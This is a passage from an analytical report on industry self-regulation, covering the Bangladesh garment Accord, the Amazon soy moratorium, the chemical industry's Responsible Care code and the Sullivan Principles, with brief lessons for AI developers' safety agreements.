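Ahlquist and Mosley report that by 2018 Accord inspectors had visited more than 2,000 factories and recorded over 150,000 fire, electrical and structural hazards. Factories had fixed nearly 90% of those found in the first round of visits. Inspectors returned every three or four months, and more often where the danger was greater.

An average like this can hide many factories that lag behind. In January 2018, when the overall rate stood at 83%, only 500 of some 1,800 factories had completed 90% or more of their repairs. The figures also come from the Accord's own records, and no comparison group shows how many repairs factories would have made anyway. The Alliance reported in December 2018 that 428 factories, out of the 600 to 700 that supplied its members, had completed all the important items in their repair plans. It counted differently, so the two records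 cannot be ranked, but its results were clearly more than cosmetic.

The best causal evidence also comes from the Alliance. Since 2013, Bangladeshi law has required factories with 50 or more workers to have a joint safety committee of workers and managers, but many factories ignored it. In 2017 and 2018, Boudreau worked with the Alliance to enforce the rule at 41 factories chosen by lottery, while 43 others were scheduled for later. The chosen factories received two days of training for committee members, wrote a plan and then received calls, emails and visits for six months. Managers knew that repeatedly failing to show progress could move their factory towards suspension, which would mean losing orders from all 29 buyers.

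About five months after the first visit, compliance with the committee law was 0.22 standard deviations higher at these factories than at those still waiting. An index of safety conditions and awareness was 0.16 standard deviations higher, and the share of workers visiting the factory clinic fell by 15–16%. Recorded injuries rose slightly, mainly because workers reported more minor ones. Wages and employment did not fall, and there was no sign of a large productivity loss. Some of the gain had faded by the last visit, nine or ten months after the start. Compliance was still higher, but the difference in safety conditions was no longer statistically significant. Well-run factories accounted for most of the improvement, and badly run ones hardly changed.

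The Alliance helped to pay for the study but could not review or veto it. The results show that foreign buyers can get suppliers to obey a safety law that the state barely enforces, if the buyers act together and can withdraw their orders. They do not show that arbitration against brands made factories safer, because Alliance members faced none. The two schemes were set up to reduce the risk of disasters like Rana Plaza, which are too rare for a trial of 84 factories to detect a change in their likelihood. Nobody died at those factories during the study.

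Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, study how garment workers as a whole fared after the collapse. They treat the safety schemes as one part of a wider response that also included a higher minimum wage and retailers' new reluctance to allow subcontracting to smaller factories. Nagashima (2024), in *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector?*, describes the published finding as a dramatic improvement in both wages and working conditions.

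Earlier versions reported worse results for pay. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) used six rounds of the national labour force survey to compare garment workers with a weighted mix of workers in other industries. Working conditions improved, but women's wages rose at first and then fell, and were down by an estimated 20% three years after the collapse. A VoxEU column about the first version, from 2019, reported that conditions had improved by 0.45 standard deviations and that women were 19 percentage points less likely to have a written contract by 2016.

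All the versions show better conditions, so that finding is fairly solid. The wage estimate evidently depends on how the comparison is made. The published result should take precedence, but it is weaker support for the claim that the reforms raised pay. The loss of contracts is a working-paper result and deserves even less weight. None of the versions can separate the Accord's effect from that of the minimum wage, which rose in the same year.

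### Who pays, and who should inspect

Factory owners complained that the brands wanted safe buildings but would not pay for them. Before Rana Plaza, labour groups estimated that raising the prices paid to factories by about 3% a year would cover the work, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights* (2013). If such increases compound, prices would be about 16% higher after five years, which is a lot in a trade where buyers can move to another country. The Accord set no such increase, and its signatories could still cut prices as long as the factory could afford repairs. Ahlquist and Mosley note that observers often pointed to the gap between the cost of the work and the owners' funds.

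The unions answered by pointing to the clause on affordable repairs, and the second arbitration showed that they could use it to obtain money. That remedy is slow for an owner who needs a loan this year, and owners could not invoke the clause themselves because they were not parties to the agreement. The fear that higher costs would drive buyers away has less support. Ahlquist and Mosley found that shipments from Bangladesh to the United States were stable after 2013, though they could not rule out that buyers had held back from expanding there.

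The sociologist Tim Bartley objects that when foreign brands pay for inspections, the government faces less pressure to enforce its own laws, an argument Ahlquist and Mosley share in part. When the brands leave, the country may be no better at protecting its workers. Factories that sew for the local market or for unbranded importers were never protected. For example, at least 16 people died in a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in the Mirpur district of Dhaka, where locked exits contributed to the deaths. No Accord signatory had listed the factory, so the scheme's inspectors had no reason to go there.

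Defenders can reply that there was little state enforcement to displace. Factory owners had close ties to politicians, and the government took more than two years to write the rules for the safety committees it had made compulsory in 2013. The brands also undertook to align their work with the government's fire-safety plan, and the chief inspector was to help train state inspectors. In July 2026 the government's factory inspectorate halted production at three garment factories over building safety (Singsit, 2026, *DIFE halts production at three garment factories over safety concerns*). This one case counts against the idea that private inspection had left the state with nothing to do, but it cannot show whether the Accord helped or delayed the inspectorate's development.

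### From the 2018 court order to the 2026 renewal talks

The government eventually wanted to take back responsibility for factory safety. Brands and unions had agreed in June 2017 to extend the Accord until May 2021, or until a joint committee that included the government and the manufacturers decided unanimously that a national regulator was ready. In May 2018, before the extension began, the Bangladeshi High Court ordered the Accord to end its work by November. The Supreme Court suspended the order, but the Accord's position was now insecure. Arbitration in The Hague could enforce the brands' commitments but could not override a Bangladeshi court. The Alliance avoided the problem by closing at the end of 2018, as its agreement provided, and 22 of its 29 members joined a successor called Nirapon.

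As a compromise, a new local body, the RMG Sustainability Council (RMG stands for ready-made garments), took over the inspections, training and complaints system in June 2020. Factory owners hold a third of the seats on its board, according to Rappler (2021), which gave them a say in the inspectorate for the first time. Unions feared that the brands' binding duties would end with the old structure. "Without a legally binding agreement, no factory is safe," the Bangladeshi union leader Babul Akter warned. The manufacturers' association replied that it wanted whatever agreement the most brands would sign.

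After a three-month extension for more talks, brands and unions signed a new 26-month agreement in August 2021, which kept the binding commitments and became the International Accord. Since then, the brands have owed their duties to the unions under a contract, while the local council has carried out inspections. This arrangement preserved the penalty S. Whether it preserved p, the chance that a breach comes to light, depends on how far the council's engineers can act against the wishes of the factory owners on its board.

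By September 2026 the International Accord had 300 signatories from 26 countries, more than any earlier version. They buy about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and from Pakistan, where a sister agreement began in 2023. Their suppliers in the two countries employ 3.4 million people in more than 2,000 factories. Membership has grown even though the agreement exposes its members to legal claims and there has been no other disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza to draw the same publicity.

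On the thirteenth anniversary of the collapse, the organization acknowledged that hundreds of Bangladeshi factories still had not removed all the hazards inspectors had found. The International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* reports at least nine deaths after gas exploded at Pretty Composite Textiles, near Dhaka, on 20 September 2026. The council's engineers think a spark from an electric supply line may have set it off.

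The agreement's narrow scope has also caused friction. Brands and unions planned to extend its complaints system, which had handled more than 4,000 safety complaints, to disputes over wages and severance from November 2025. By February 2026 the council's board had put this on hold in favour of a slower rollout. Pay remains outside the binding part of the agreement, and in November 2026 campaigners were asking brands to support Bangladeshi workers after protests over the minimum wage (Lawler 2026, *Fashion brands urged to back Bangladesh workers*).

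The international framework renews automatically for another three years, but the Bangladesh agreement must be renegotiated to continue beyond 31 December 2026, and in April the brands and unions were preparing to do so. A company can leave without breaking a promise only when an agreement comes up for renewal. When the Pakistan agreement came up at the start of 2026, more than 100 brands signed again, but four, including Hugo Boss and the Polish group LPP, indicated that they would not, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord*.

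## The Amazon soy moratorium

Most of the world's soy goes into animal feed, so few shoppers think of themselves as buying it. In April 2006 Greenpeace published *Eating Up the Amazon*, which traced soybeans from newly cleared Brazilian rainforest, through a river port run by the American grain trader Cargill, to the European chickens in McDonald's meals. Activists in chicken costumes then turned up at McDonald's restaurants in Britain. McDonald's soon began working with Greenpeace to press the traders. On 24 July 2006 the traders' two Brazilian associations announced that their members would stop buying soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon.

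The better known of the two is ABIOVE, the Brazilian Association of Vegetable Oil Industries, whose members include Cargill, Bunge and the Chinese state-owned Cofco. Grain traders sell to other companies and have no brand that shoppers would recognise, so they had less to fear from a campaign. Greenpeace therefore targeted a customer that did have a brand. It also helped that a handful of traders bought soy from thousands of farms and exported it. The original promise was for two years, but the members kept renewing it and made it open-ended in 2016.

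### How the ban worked

The moratorium barred members from buying soy grown on land in the Amazon biome cleared after 22 July 2008. The traders first set the cutoff in 2006, then moved it to match the Forest Code, Brazil's main law on private forest land, which treats clearing before the 2008 date more leniently.

Associated Press' *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur deforestation* describes how the moratorium was enforced. Satellite images showed where forest had recently disappeared and whether soy now grew there, and the government's farm register showed whose land it was. Traders then had to stop buying from farms growing soy there, and independent auditors checked the traders' supplier lists each year.

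Satellite monitoring cost less than clothing audits and was harder to deceive, since factories can coach workers before an inspection. The property register was less reliable, because owners declare their own boundaries and officials have checked only a small share of the entries. The rule also applied to individual fields rather than whole farms, so a farmer could clear forest for cattle and still sell soy from older land next to it. *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs et al., 2015) counted more than 600 soy farms in the state of Mato Grosso that had cleared forest illegally since the pact began, while the traders had excluded only 115.

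The moratorium did well on two of the five tests of a binding promise, precision and inspection, and badly on the other three. No outsider could take a trader to arbitration, and a trader that left would face no penalty except bad publicity. The pact also lacked the support of the whole government. The environment ministry supported it, but Silvio Farnese told a hearing of the Senado Federal, Brazil's upper house, in May 2026 that the agriculture ministry had taken no part in it.

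### How much forest it saved

Gibbs and colleagues used satellite images to identify what new soy fields had replaced. In the two years before the moratorium, nearly 30% of soy expansion in the Amazon came directly from forest. By 2014 the share was about 1%. Farmers kept planting new soy fields, mostly on old pasture. In the Cerrado, the savanna to the south and east where the moratorium did not apply, 11% to 23% of each year's expansion still came from native vegetation.

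A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the change was due to the traders, because the federal government was cracking down on illegal clearing in the same years and clearing for cattle fell too. Heilmayr and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, tried to separate the traders' effect from these other changes with a method called triple differences. Inside the Amazon, they compared the change in clearing on land suited to soy with the change on land where soy grows badly. They made the same comparison in the Cerrado and subtracted that result from the Amazon result.

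Suppose, with invented figures, that clearing fell by 1.5 percentage points on suitable Amazon land and by 0.7 on unsuitable land, a gap of 0.8. If the same gap in the Cerrado was 0.2, the ban's estimated effect is the remaining 0.6. The actual estimate was 0.66 points, give or take 0.32. Over the first decade, that comes to 18,000 square kilometres of forest saved, give or take 9,000, and about 35% less clearing than there would otherwise have been.

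The method answers most of the public-policy objection. Police raids on illegal clearing should deter ranchers as well as soy farmers, so the first comparison cancels out their effect, and a drop in the soy price would also affect the Cerrado. But the method can't rule out the effect of a policy aimed specifically at the Amazon's soy districts. Heilmayr and colleagues also concluded that the ban succeeded partly because of the public farm register and the state's satellite monitoring.

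Displacement is the harder objection. If the ban drove soy farmers into the Cerrado, or if ranchers sold their pasture to soy farmers and cleared forest elsewhere, clearing would rise on the land the study uses for comparison, and the study would overstate the ban's effect. Heilmayr and colleagues looked for both and found little evidence of either. But a rancher who sells pasture and clears forest several hundred kilometres away is hard to identify in such data, so some displacement may have gone undetected.

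According to Repórter Brasil (2026), the soy farmers' association Aprosoja submitted a Brazilian competition institute's paper to the Supreme Court, arguing that the pact did not reduce deforestation at all. Academics interviewed by the outlet found flaws in the paper's method. The triple comparison is better evidence, although the true effect could be half as large as its central estimate.

### The farmers' objections

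Under the Forest Code, a landowner in the Amazon must keep 80% of the property as forest and may clear the other 20%. The moratorium made no such allowance, so the main exporters would not buy soy grown on cleared land even if the farmer had all the required permits. Farmers had not signed the moratorium and received no compensation under it. Aprosoja calls it "a private restriction with no legal basis and no compensation".

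The pact's defenders reply that few farmers lost much. Bouças (2026), in *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation*, reports figures from a July 2026 article in the journal *Science*. Only 739,000 hectares legally cleared since 2008 were available for soy, and farms already growing soy could legally clear just 60,000 more hectares for it. Soy acreage more than tripled under the ban. The researchers also found no systematic difference between the prices paid to farmers in municipalities inside and outside the agreement.

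Tiago Reis of WWF-Brazil, a co-author, said this disproved the accusation that the traders had formed a cartel. That goes too far, because an average price shows little about the farmer whose crop the big exporters refused, and an agreement among competitors not to deal with certain suppliers can raise a competition problem even if average prices do not change. Greenpeace, which supported the pact from the start, also had a co-author on the article.

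### The competition case and the tax law

The farmers had allies in Congress, where the lower house's agriculture committee complained about the moratorium to Brazil's competition authority, Cade. Brasil de Fato's *Brazil’s agribusiness giants quit Soy Moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026) notes that the committee's chair, Rodolfo Nogueira, is a soy producer. In 2025 Cade temporarily suspended the agreement, which exposed the traders and their associations to fines. In a separate suit, plaintiffs in Mato Grosso sought more than 1 billion reais for losses they blamed on the moratorium.

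Meanwhile Mato Grosso, the state that grows the most soy, had passed Law 12,709 in 2024, which denied tax incentives and public land to companies in agreements like the moratorium. The plaintiffs argued, according to a Supreme Federal Court decision (STF, 2025), that the law also covered any agribusiness company whose own purchasing policy avoided soy, maize or cattle from recently cleared land. On that reading, a trader that left the moratorium but kept the same rule for itself would still lose the benefits.

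The Communist Party of Brazil challenged the law, and on 26 December 2024, days before it was due to take effect, Justice Flávio Dino suspended it. Justice Toffoli lists Dino's reasons, including that the state was using tax law as a punishment and distorting competition between companies. Four months later Dino partly reversed his decision and restored the tax clause with effect from 1 January 2026, according to the vote of a third justice (Fachin, 2025). This gave the traders eight months to decide. In November 2025 Dino also froze all court and administrative cases about the moratorium across the country, including Cade's.

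### The withdrawal of January 2026

*Soy Trading Firms To Abandon Amazon Protection Pact In Brazil* (Mano and Andreoni, 2025) reported on 29 December 2025 that some of the largest traders were preparing to leave the moratorium to keep their tax benefits. The tax clause took effect three days later.

Accounts differ on when the moratorium ended, partly because nobody ever formally dissolved it. The best date is Monday 5 January 2026. According to Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* (2026), Mato Grosso's governor announced that day that ABIOVE had given official notice that it and major traders were leaving. ABIOVE said only that it had "initiated talks" to exit, but its name and those of about two-thirds of the companies had already disappeared from the agreement's website. André Lima, the environment ministry's secretary for deforestation control, told the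 Associated Press that the moratorium had in effect ended.

The timing suggests that the tax law was the decisive factor, since Cade's case was frozen that week and the tax clause was not. The amount of money at stake is less clear. The president of the state's soy farmers' association, citing state estimates, put the incentives at about 4 billion reais ($744 million) a year, whereas a preliminary report by state auditors found about 4.7 billion reais over the whole period from 2019 to 2024. The auditors' figure deserves more trust than one quoted by the pact's chief opponent. Even that lower figure comes to roughly $140 million a year, shared among a fairly small number of companies.

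The traders had little reason to accept that loss. Their agreement contained no penalty for leaving, so S was zero in the inequality p(S + R) > C. R had also shrunk. Europe, where the campaign began, bought less than 14% of Brazil's soy exports by 2026, according to the farmers' association, and China was the largest buyer. Later in January, European retailers still urged the traders to keep following the moratorium.

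ABIOVE promised that each company would meet its foreign customers' demands individually. That leaves campaigners with many separate policies to check instead of one rule and one list of excluded farms. The promise may also be hard to keep, because a state law might penalise individual policies too.

### The Supreme Court's ruling

Early in 2026 the court sent the dispute to conciliation for 90 days, but ruled on it on 12 August. The justices held that the moratorium was constitutional and ordered an end to the proceedings against it, including those at Cade. They also upheld the laws of Mato Grosso and Rondônia that deny benefits to the moratorium's members. *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições com “ideia de equilíbrio” de Dino* (Macia, 2026) quotes Dino's reasoning that companies may buy soy from whomever they like, but the state need not adjust its incentives to suit them.

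Richter (2026) reports in *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja* that six Supreme Court justices voted to uphold the pact. The other three, including Toffoli, thought Cade should decide whether it was valid. Edson Fachin, the court's president, supported the pact but would have struck down the state laws, arguing that a government may not use taxes to penalise those who protect the environment more than the law requires.

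The traders won the legal argument seven months after they had left the moratorium, but they did not rejoin. *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium* (Sá Pessoa, 2026) reports that ABIOVE welcomed the ruling but referred to the pact in the past tense. The farmers' association promised to fight any successor.

The competition case was the more obvious legal threat, and any rivals that agree on a common safety rule, including AI developers, could face one like it. But the traders could defend themselves against Cade in court, and they won. They had no such defence against a state that left the agreement lawful but made membership expensive. The Accord, by contrast, faced a court order, which a higher court could suspend. An exit fee like the Alliance's might have delayed the traders' departure, but a government can keep raising the cost of staying until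 it exceeds any fee that companies would agree to in advance.

Tocantins and Maranhão have passed similar laws, and bills were pending in Pará and Goiás in July 2026. Cristiane Mazzetti of Greenpeace Brazil, who co-wrote the *Science* article, warned before the ruling that upholding the laws would make companies less willing to promise more than the Forest Code requires, in soy and other supply chains.

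### Clearing since the withdrawal

The forest has not visibly suffered so far. INPE, Brazil's national space research institute, reports in *Brasil alcança menores taxas de desmatamento da série histórica na Amazônia* (2026) that Amazon clearing fell 41.8% in the year to July 2026. Ritchie (2026), in *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon falls to its lowest year on record*, puts the total at about 3,300 square kilometres, the lowest since records began in 1988, and credits President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government with the decline. Aprosoja had used earlier alerts from the same period to argue that the pact's collapse did no harm.

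It is too early to tell. The pact was still in force for the first five months of that year, and a farmer who decides in January to open new land for soy will not usually harvest a crop from it for some time. Companies are also still barred from buying soy grown on illegally cleared land. Lima estimates that only 10–15% of clearing is legal, and the moratorium was the only restraint on that part.

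The *Science* article forecasts an extra 1.4 million hectares of clearing by 2035, equal to 17% of the Amazon's losses in the past decade. Over ten years, that averages 1,400 square kilometres a year, more than 40% of the latest annual total. A preliminary study by the Amazon Environmental Research Institute, a Brazilian non-profit, suggests that ending the pact could raise deforestation by up to 30% by 2045. Lima disputed this, saying it was unclear whether the estimate accounted for companies' own commitments or for foreign laws against imports linked to deforestation. Lima expects legal clearing for soy to grow, but thinks total deforestation could keep falling, at a slower rate, if the government keeps up its enforcement.

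## The chemical industry's Responsible Care code after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The leak killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people and injured many thousands more (Barnett and King, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, 2008). It was the deadliest industrial accident on record at the time. The American chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that its main trade association made compulsory for members in 1989.

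Of the historical cases, this one involves the hazard most like AI's. Inspectors can photograph locked fire exits and satellites can photograph cleared fields, but a chemical plant may run for years without a serious release, and its neighbours cannot tell from that record whether the next release will be trivial or catastrophic. Outsiders have the same difficulty with a powerful AI model, whose worst failures may be rare and unlike earlier ones. Barnett and King cite research finding that a train wreck that kills many may cause little alarm beyond the victims' families, while a small incident in a poorly understood system, such as a DNA laboratory, can frighten the public as a sign of worse to come.

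### An industry judged as a whole

In polls that King and Lenox cite, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. Some insurers also treated the companies alike. One broker said that Bhopal had given underwriters "an excuse to say no" to any business connected with chemicals.

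Concern for people in India was probably only part of the pressure on the chemical industry. Many Americans lived near chemical plants, and Union Carbide's plant at Institute, West Virginia, leaked soon after Bhopal. The case is therefore weaker evidence about pressure over purely distant harms than the garment campaigns are.

Barnett and King measured how much one company's accident hurt the share prices of others. They studied 92 accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 that each injured or killed someone, and tracked the shares of 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each accident. Before Bhopal, an average accident took about 0.3% off the value of other companies in the same line of business. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it took off about 1.1%. Dave Buzelli, a vice president at Dow Chemical, said that "if another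 company had an accident, all of us would be hurt".

Other dangerous industries escaped this treatment. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002) cites an estimate that the side effects of medicines kill more than 100,000 Americans a year, yet drug companies saw no need for a code. Patients feel the benefit of a medicine directly, whereas chemical makers mostly sell to other manufacturers, so the public hears about the risks of chemicals but rarely notices the benefits. An AI developer with a popular chatbot is more like a drug company in this respect, so it may keep more goodwill after an accident than chemical makers did.

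### The code and its gaps

Responsible Care began in Canada in the mid-1980s. Its first Canadian rules required plant managers to identify and respond to nearby residents' concerns, and to tell residents about the risks. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop describe the programme as an attempt to change corporate culture, and count versions of it in 45 countries by 2000.

In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (later the American Chemistry Council) had about 180 members in the late 1990s, which together produced most of the industry's output. Its version of Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, which covered relations with neighbours, pollution, process safety, employees' health, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. The codes listed more than 100 management practices. They specified the programmes and specialists a company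 should have, but each company chose its own targets.

The association had little means of enforcing even those. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nash reports that at first only a consultant, hired by the association to add up the figures, saw individual members' results. There was no deadline until 1996, when the board told members to put every practice in place by the end of 1999. The board also began to give the names of laggards to one of its own committees. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure, but the association says it expelled nobody.

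In the mid-1990s the association added an optional review by a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team checked whether a company had, for example, a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. About half the members had gone through a review by July 2000.

Members did not always keep even their promise to be open. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an American consumer organization, called 192 member plants and asked nine questions about safety and environmental policies that the code required them to make public. Of the plants called, 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, 2014). When the group repeated the survey in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing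 and able to share the information.

The nuclear power industry, which set up its own safety body after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, had a stronger arrangement than Responsible Care. King and Lenox note that this body twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a member. The regulator then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

### Members compared with non-members

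King and Lenox could test the code because American law had required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. They matched these reports with data on the size of 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Membership in the code rose from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

The study weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic would not count the same as a pound of isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol. The weights came from the size of spill that federal rules require companies to report, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. The study then estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit that year, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A company's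 score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

Members tended to be larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals than non-members. They also operated in more polluting lines of business, and within those lines they emitted more than comparable companies.

After 1990, non-members' annual rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped non-members more than members by turning public attention towards companies that had not joined. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half.

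The finding that members improved more slowly is less secure than summaries of the study often suggest. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, and they call it "weakly supported". That stricter test had little statistical power, though, because it depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have looked worse at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. The firmer result is that membership did not speed up improvement.

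### Why a weak code suits poor performers

King and Lenox explain the pattern by arguing that a code without penalties attracts poor performers, who can use it as a "smoke screen." After an accident, a company could point to the code as proof that it took safety seriously, and in court it could argue that it had followed accepted practice. A company with this protection had less reason to spend money on improvement. Pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through its reputation, so the industry's association could defend its members by working on public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

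There is less evidence that the code attracted poor performers than that its members improved slowly. The association dates to 1872, and most of the companies that belonged in 1990 had presumably joined before the code existed. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than those that stayed out, but King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or clean ones leaving. It is safer to say that the code gave poor performers cover and no reason to leave.

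The code seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that, once it was in force, an average accident did almost no damage to other chemical companies' share prices. The improvement came from accidents at members' plants, but non-members' shares benefited as much as members' did, so non-members could free-ride. Barnett and King tested whether the memory of Bhopal had simply faded and found no sign that it had. They credit better communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, the association spent millions of dollars on advertising, and an emergency centre put responders in touch with experts after a spill.

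Some of that reassurance was justified, since a city manager who has toured a plant knows more about its safeguards. But the reassurance also weakened the pressure that had produced the code. A company has less reason to insist that a rival improve if the rival's accidents no longer hurt the company.

### Codes that expelled members

Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, summarises Lenox and Nash's comparison of four trade associations' codes, covering more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. The more polluting companies tended to join at least one programme, while the cleaner ones tended to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a record of expelling members who did not comply. Because there were only four programmes and they differed in many ways, Lenox presents expulsion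 as a likely explanation, not a proven one.

The association of chemical distributors, which store and deliver what the manufacturers make, began to expel members as its code grew stricter. The code, launched in 1991, started with self-assessment, and the board suspended several companies that missed the first deadline. In 1995 it ended the membership of three that refused to send their policies to an outside checker. After a 1998 vote to require visits by outside auditors, nine more lost their membership for refusing.

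The distributors adopted a stricter code for commercial reasons, not because they were more virtuous than the manufacturers. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors, so each distributor faced inspections by several suppliers, and many wanted a single audit instead. Membership in the distributors' association therefore had commercial value, and a company that lost it could lose business. Nash concludes that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. However, the association kept the names of expelled companies secret, and Nash knew of no study of whether its stricter code made distribution safer.

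### Compulsory certification

In June 2002 the American Chemistry Council decided to require certification by outside auditors. One reason, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, was that membership no longer set a company apart, because the law covered 75% of the code's activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Members had to pass audits at their headquarters and plants by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years.

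When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported on King and Lenox's work, the council cited these changes in its defence. Terry Yosie, who spoke for the programme, said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme would have outside verification. Yosie added that the United Nations summit in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. King, writing for the Tuck School of Business, cites a federal report that credits the study with a direct role in improving the programme.

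Certification does not seem to have affected accidents or emissions at members' plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compares members' plants with others before and after the certification requirement took effect in 2005, using data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. It finds no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Vidovic and colleagues made a similar comparison for emissions, and the version published in 2019 also reports no discernible effect.

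One reason may be that auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, while the programme still did not require any particular level of emissions. Laws now covered most of the code and applied to non-members too, so certification could make less difference.

The best evidence in the code's favour comes from the years before certification. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which compared members with similar non-members, estimated that membership prevented 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. Even the smaller figure implies savings of $180 million a year. But the same researchers found in a separate study that membership made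 pollution worse.

Li and colleagues suggest that companies have their own reasons to prevent accidents. An explosion destroys the company's plant and injures its staff, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. In the inequality p(S + R) > C, preventing accidents recovers part of its cost C even without outside scrutiny. Advice from other members may then be enough to change behaviour without any penalty. When Li and colleagues applied a similar method to 1995–2010, they no longer found a significant reduction in accidents among members. Either the early gains had run out or non-members had caught up.

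AI developers have a similar private reason to stop a model from damaging their own systems. They have less reason to pay to prevent a customer from using the model against strangers, and a code without penalties is least likely to help prevent that kind of harm. Such harm would also be harder to study. King and Lenox studied one of the most closely measured industries in the United States, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many others.

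## Investor pressure: the Sullivan Principles and the mine-waste dam standard

The chemical makers' code was weak partly because nobody outside the industry could penalize a member for ignoring it. Shareholders have more power than most outsiders because they own part of the company. They can question its managers, vote against its directors or sell their shares. Church funds, universities and public pension funds have used these powers on behalf of people far away, first to oppose apartheid in South Africa and then, after a Brazilian dam collapsed in 2019, to press mining companies over dam safety.

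### The Sullivan Principles

Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister and civil rights leader from Philadelphia, joined the board of General Motors in 1971. In 1977 he launched a code of conduct for American companies in South Africa, where the law separated people by race and denied the Black majority a vote. Twelve major companies signed at first (Webb 2023, *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible*).

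Quellen zur Geschichte der Menschenrechte's *The Sullivan Principles* (1977) reproduces the six duties. Companies had to desegregate their eating and work areas, employ people fairly, give equal pay for comparable work, train Black and other non-white employees for supervisory and technical jobs, promote more of them to management, and improve employees' lives outside work. In the mid-1980s Sullivan added a duty to work against the laws and customs that hindered social and political justice.

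The consulting firm Arthur D. Little graded every signatory each year. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Sullivan Principles* (1986) reports that signatories helped fund the programme through annual fees of $1,200 to $8,400, depending on their worldwide sales. The grader therefore depended on the companies as a group for funding, but no company could choose a more lenient grader.

In 1983 the programme also dropped 30 of its 146 signatories, some of which had not reported or had refused to pay. That figure comes from the Heritage Foundation's *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles*, a hostile account by a conservative think tank. According to the paper, many companies spent more than $100,000 on paperwork only to receive a failing grade.

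Investment newsletters printed the grades, and companies that failed received many inquiries about South Africa. Many universities and public pension funds used the code to decide which shares to sell. Boston University's *The Sullivan Principles* reports that companies that did not follow the code became targets for divestment, the sale of shares on ethical grounds.

But the grades also gave companies a reason to stay, and a company could earn the top grade while its Black employees still had no vote. When the magazine Multinational Monitor surveyed the 50 largest American corporations in 1985, most of those doing business in South Africa pointed to their high ratings, and their spokespeople rejected withdrawal, saying it would not help Black South Africans.

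Sullivan came to share some of the critics' doubts. In May 1985 he gave the South African government two years to abolish apartheid, and in June 1987, with apartheid still in place, he called on all American companies to leave the country. The companies continued the grading without him.

By then many had already decided to leave. General Motors and IBM announced in October 1986 that they would go, though they sold their businesses to local buyers who kept selling their products. That month Congress overrode President Reagan's veto to pass the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which restricted trade and bank lending. The act required American companies with at least 25 employees in South Africa to follow a code much like Sullivan's. In 1987 Congress ended American companies' credit for taxes paid there, which the oil company Mobil cited when it sold its South African business in 1989.

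Tax law also drove the soy traders out of their moratorium, but Congress, unlike Mato Grosso, had first made the voluntary code a legal minimum. Companies had other reasons to leave South Africa, including unrest and a weak economy, so it is hard to say how much the grades and share sales contributed.

### Did divestment move share prices?

Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, studied share prices around announcements of new laws, shareholder pressure and corporate departures from South Africa. They found little discernible effect on the value of banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. They attributed this to the small size of the companies' South African business. They also found weak evidence that institutional investors held more of a company's shares after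 it left the country.

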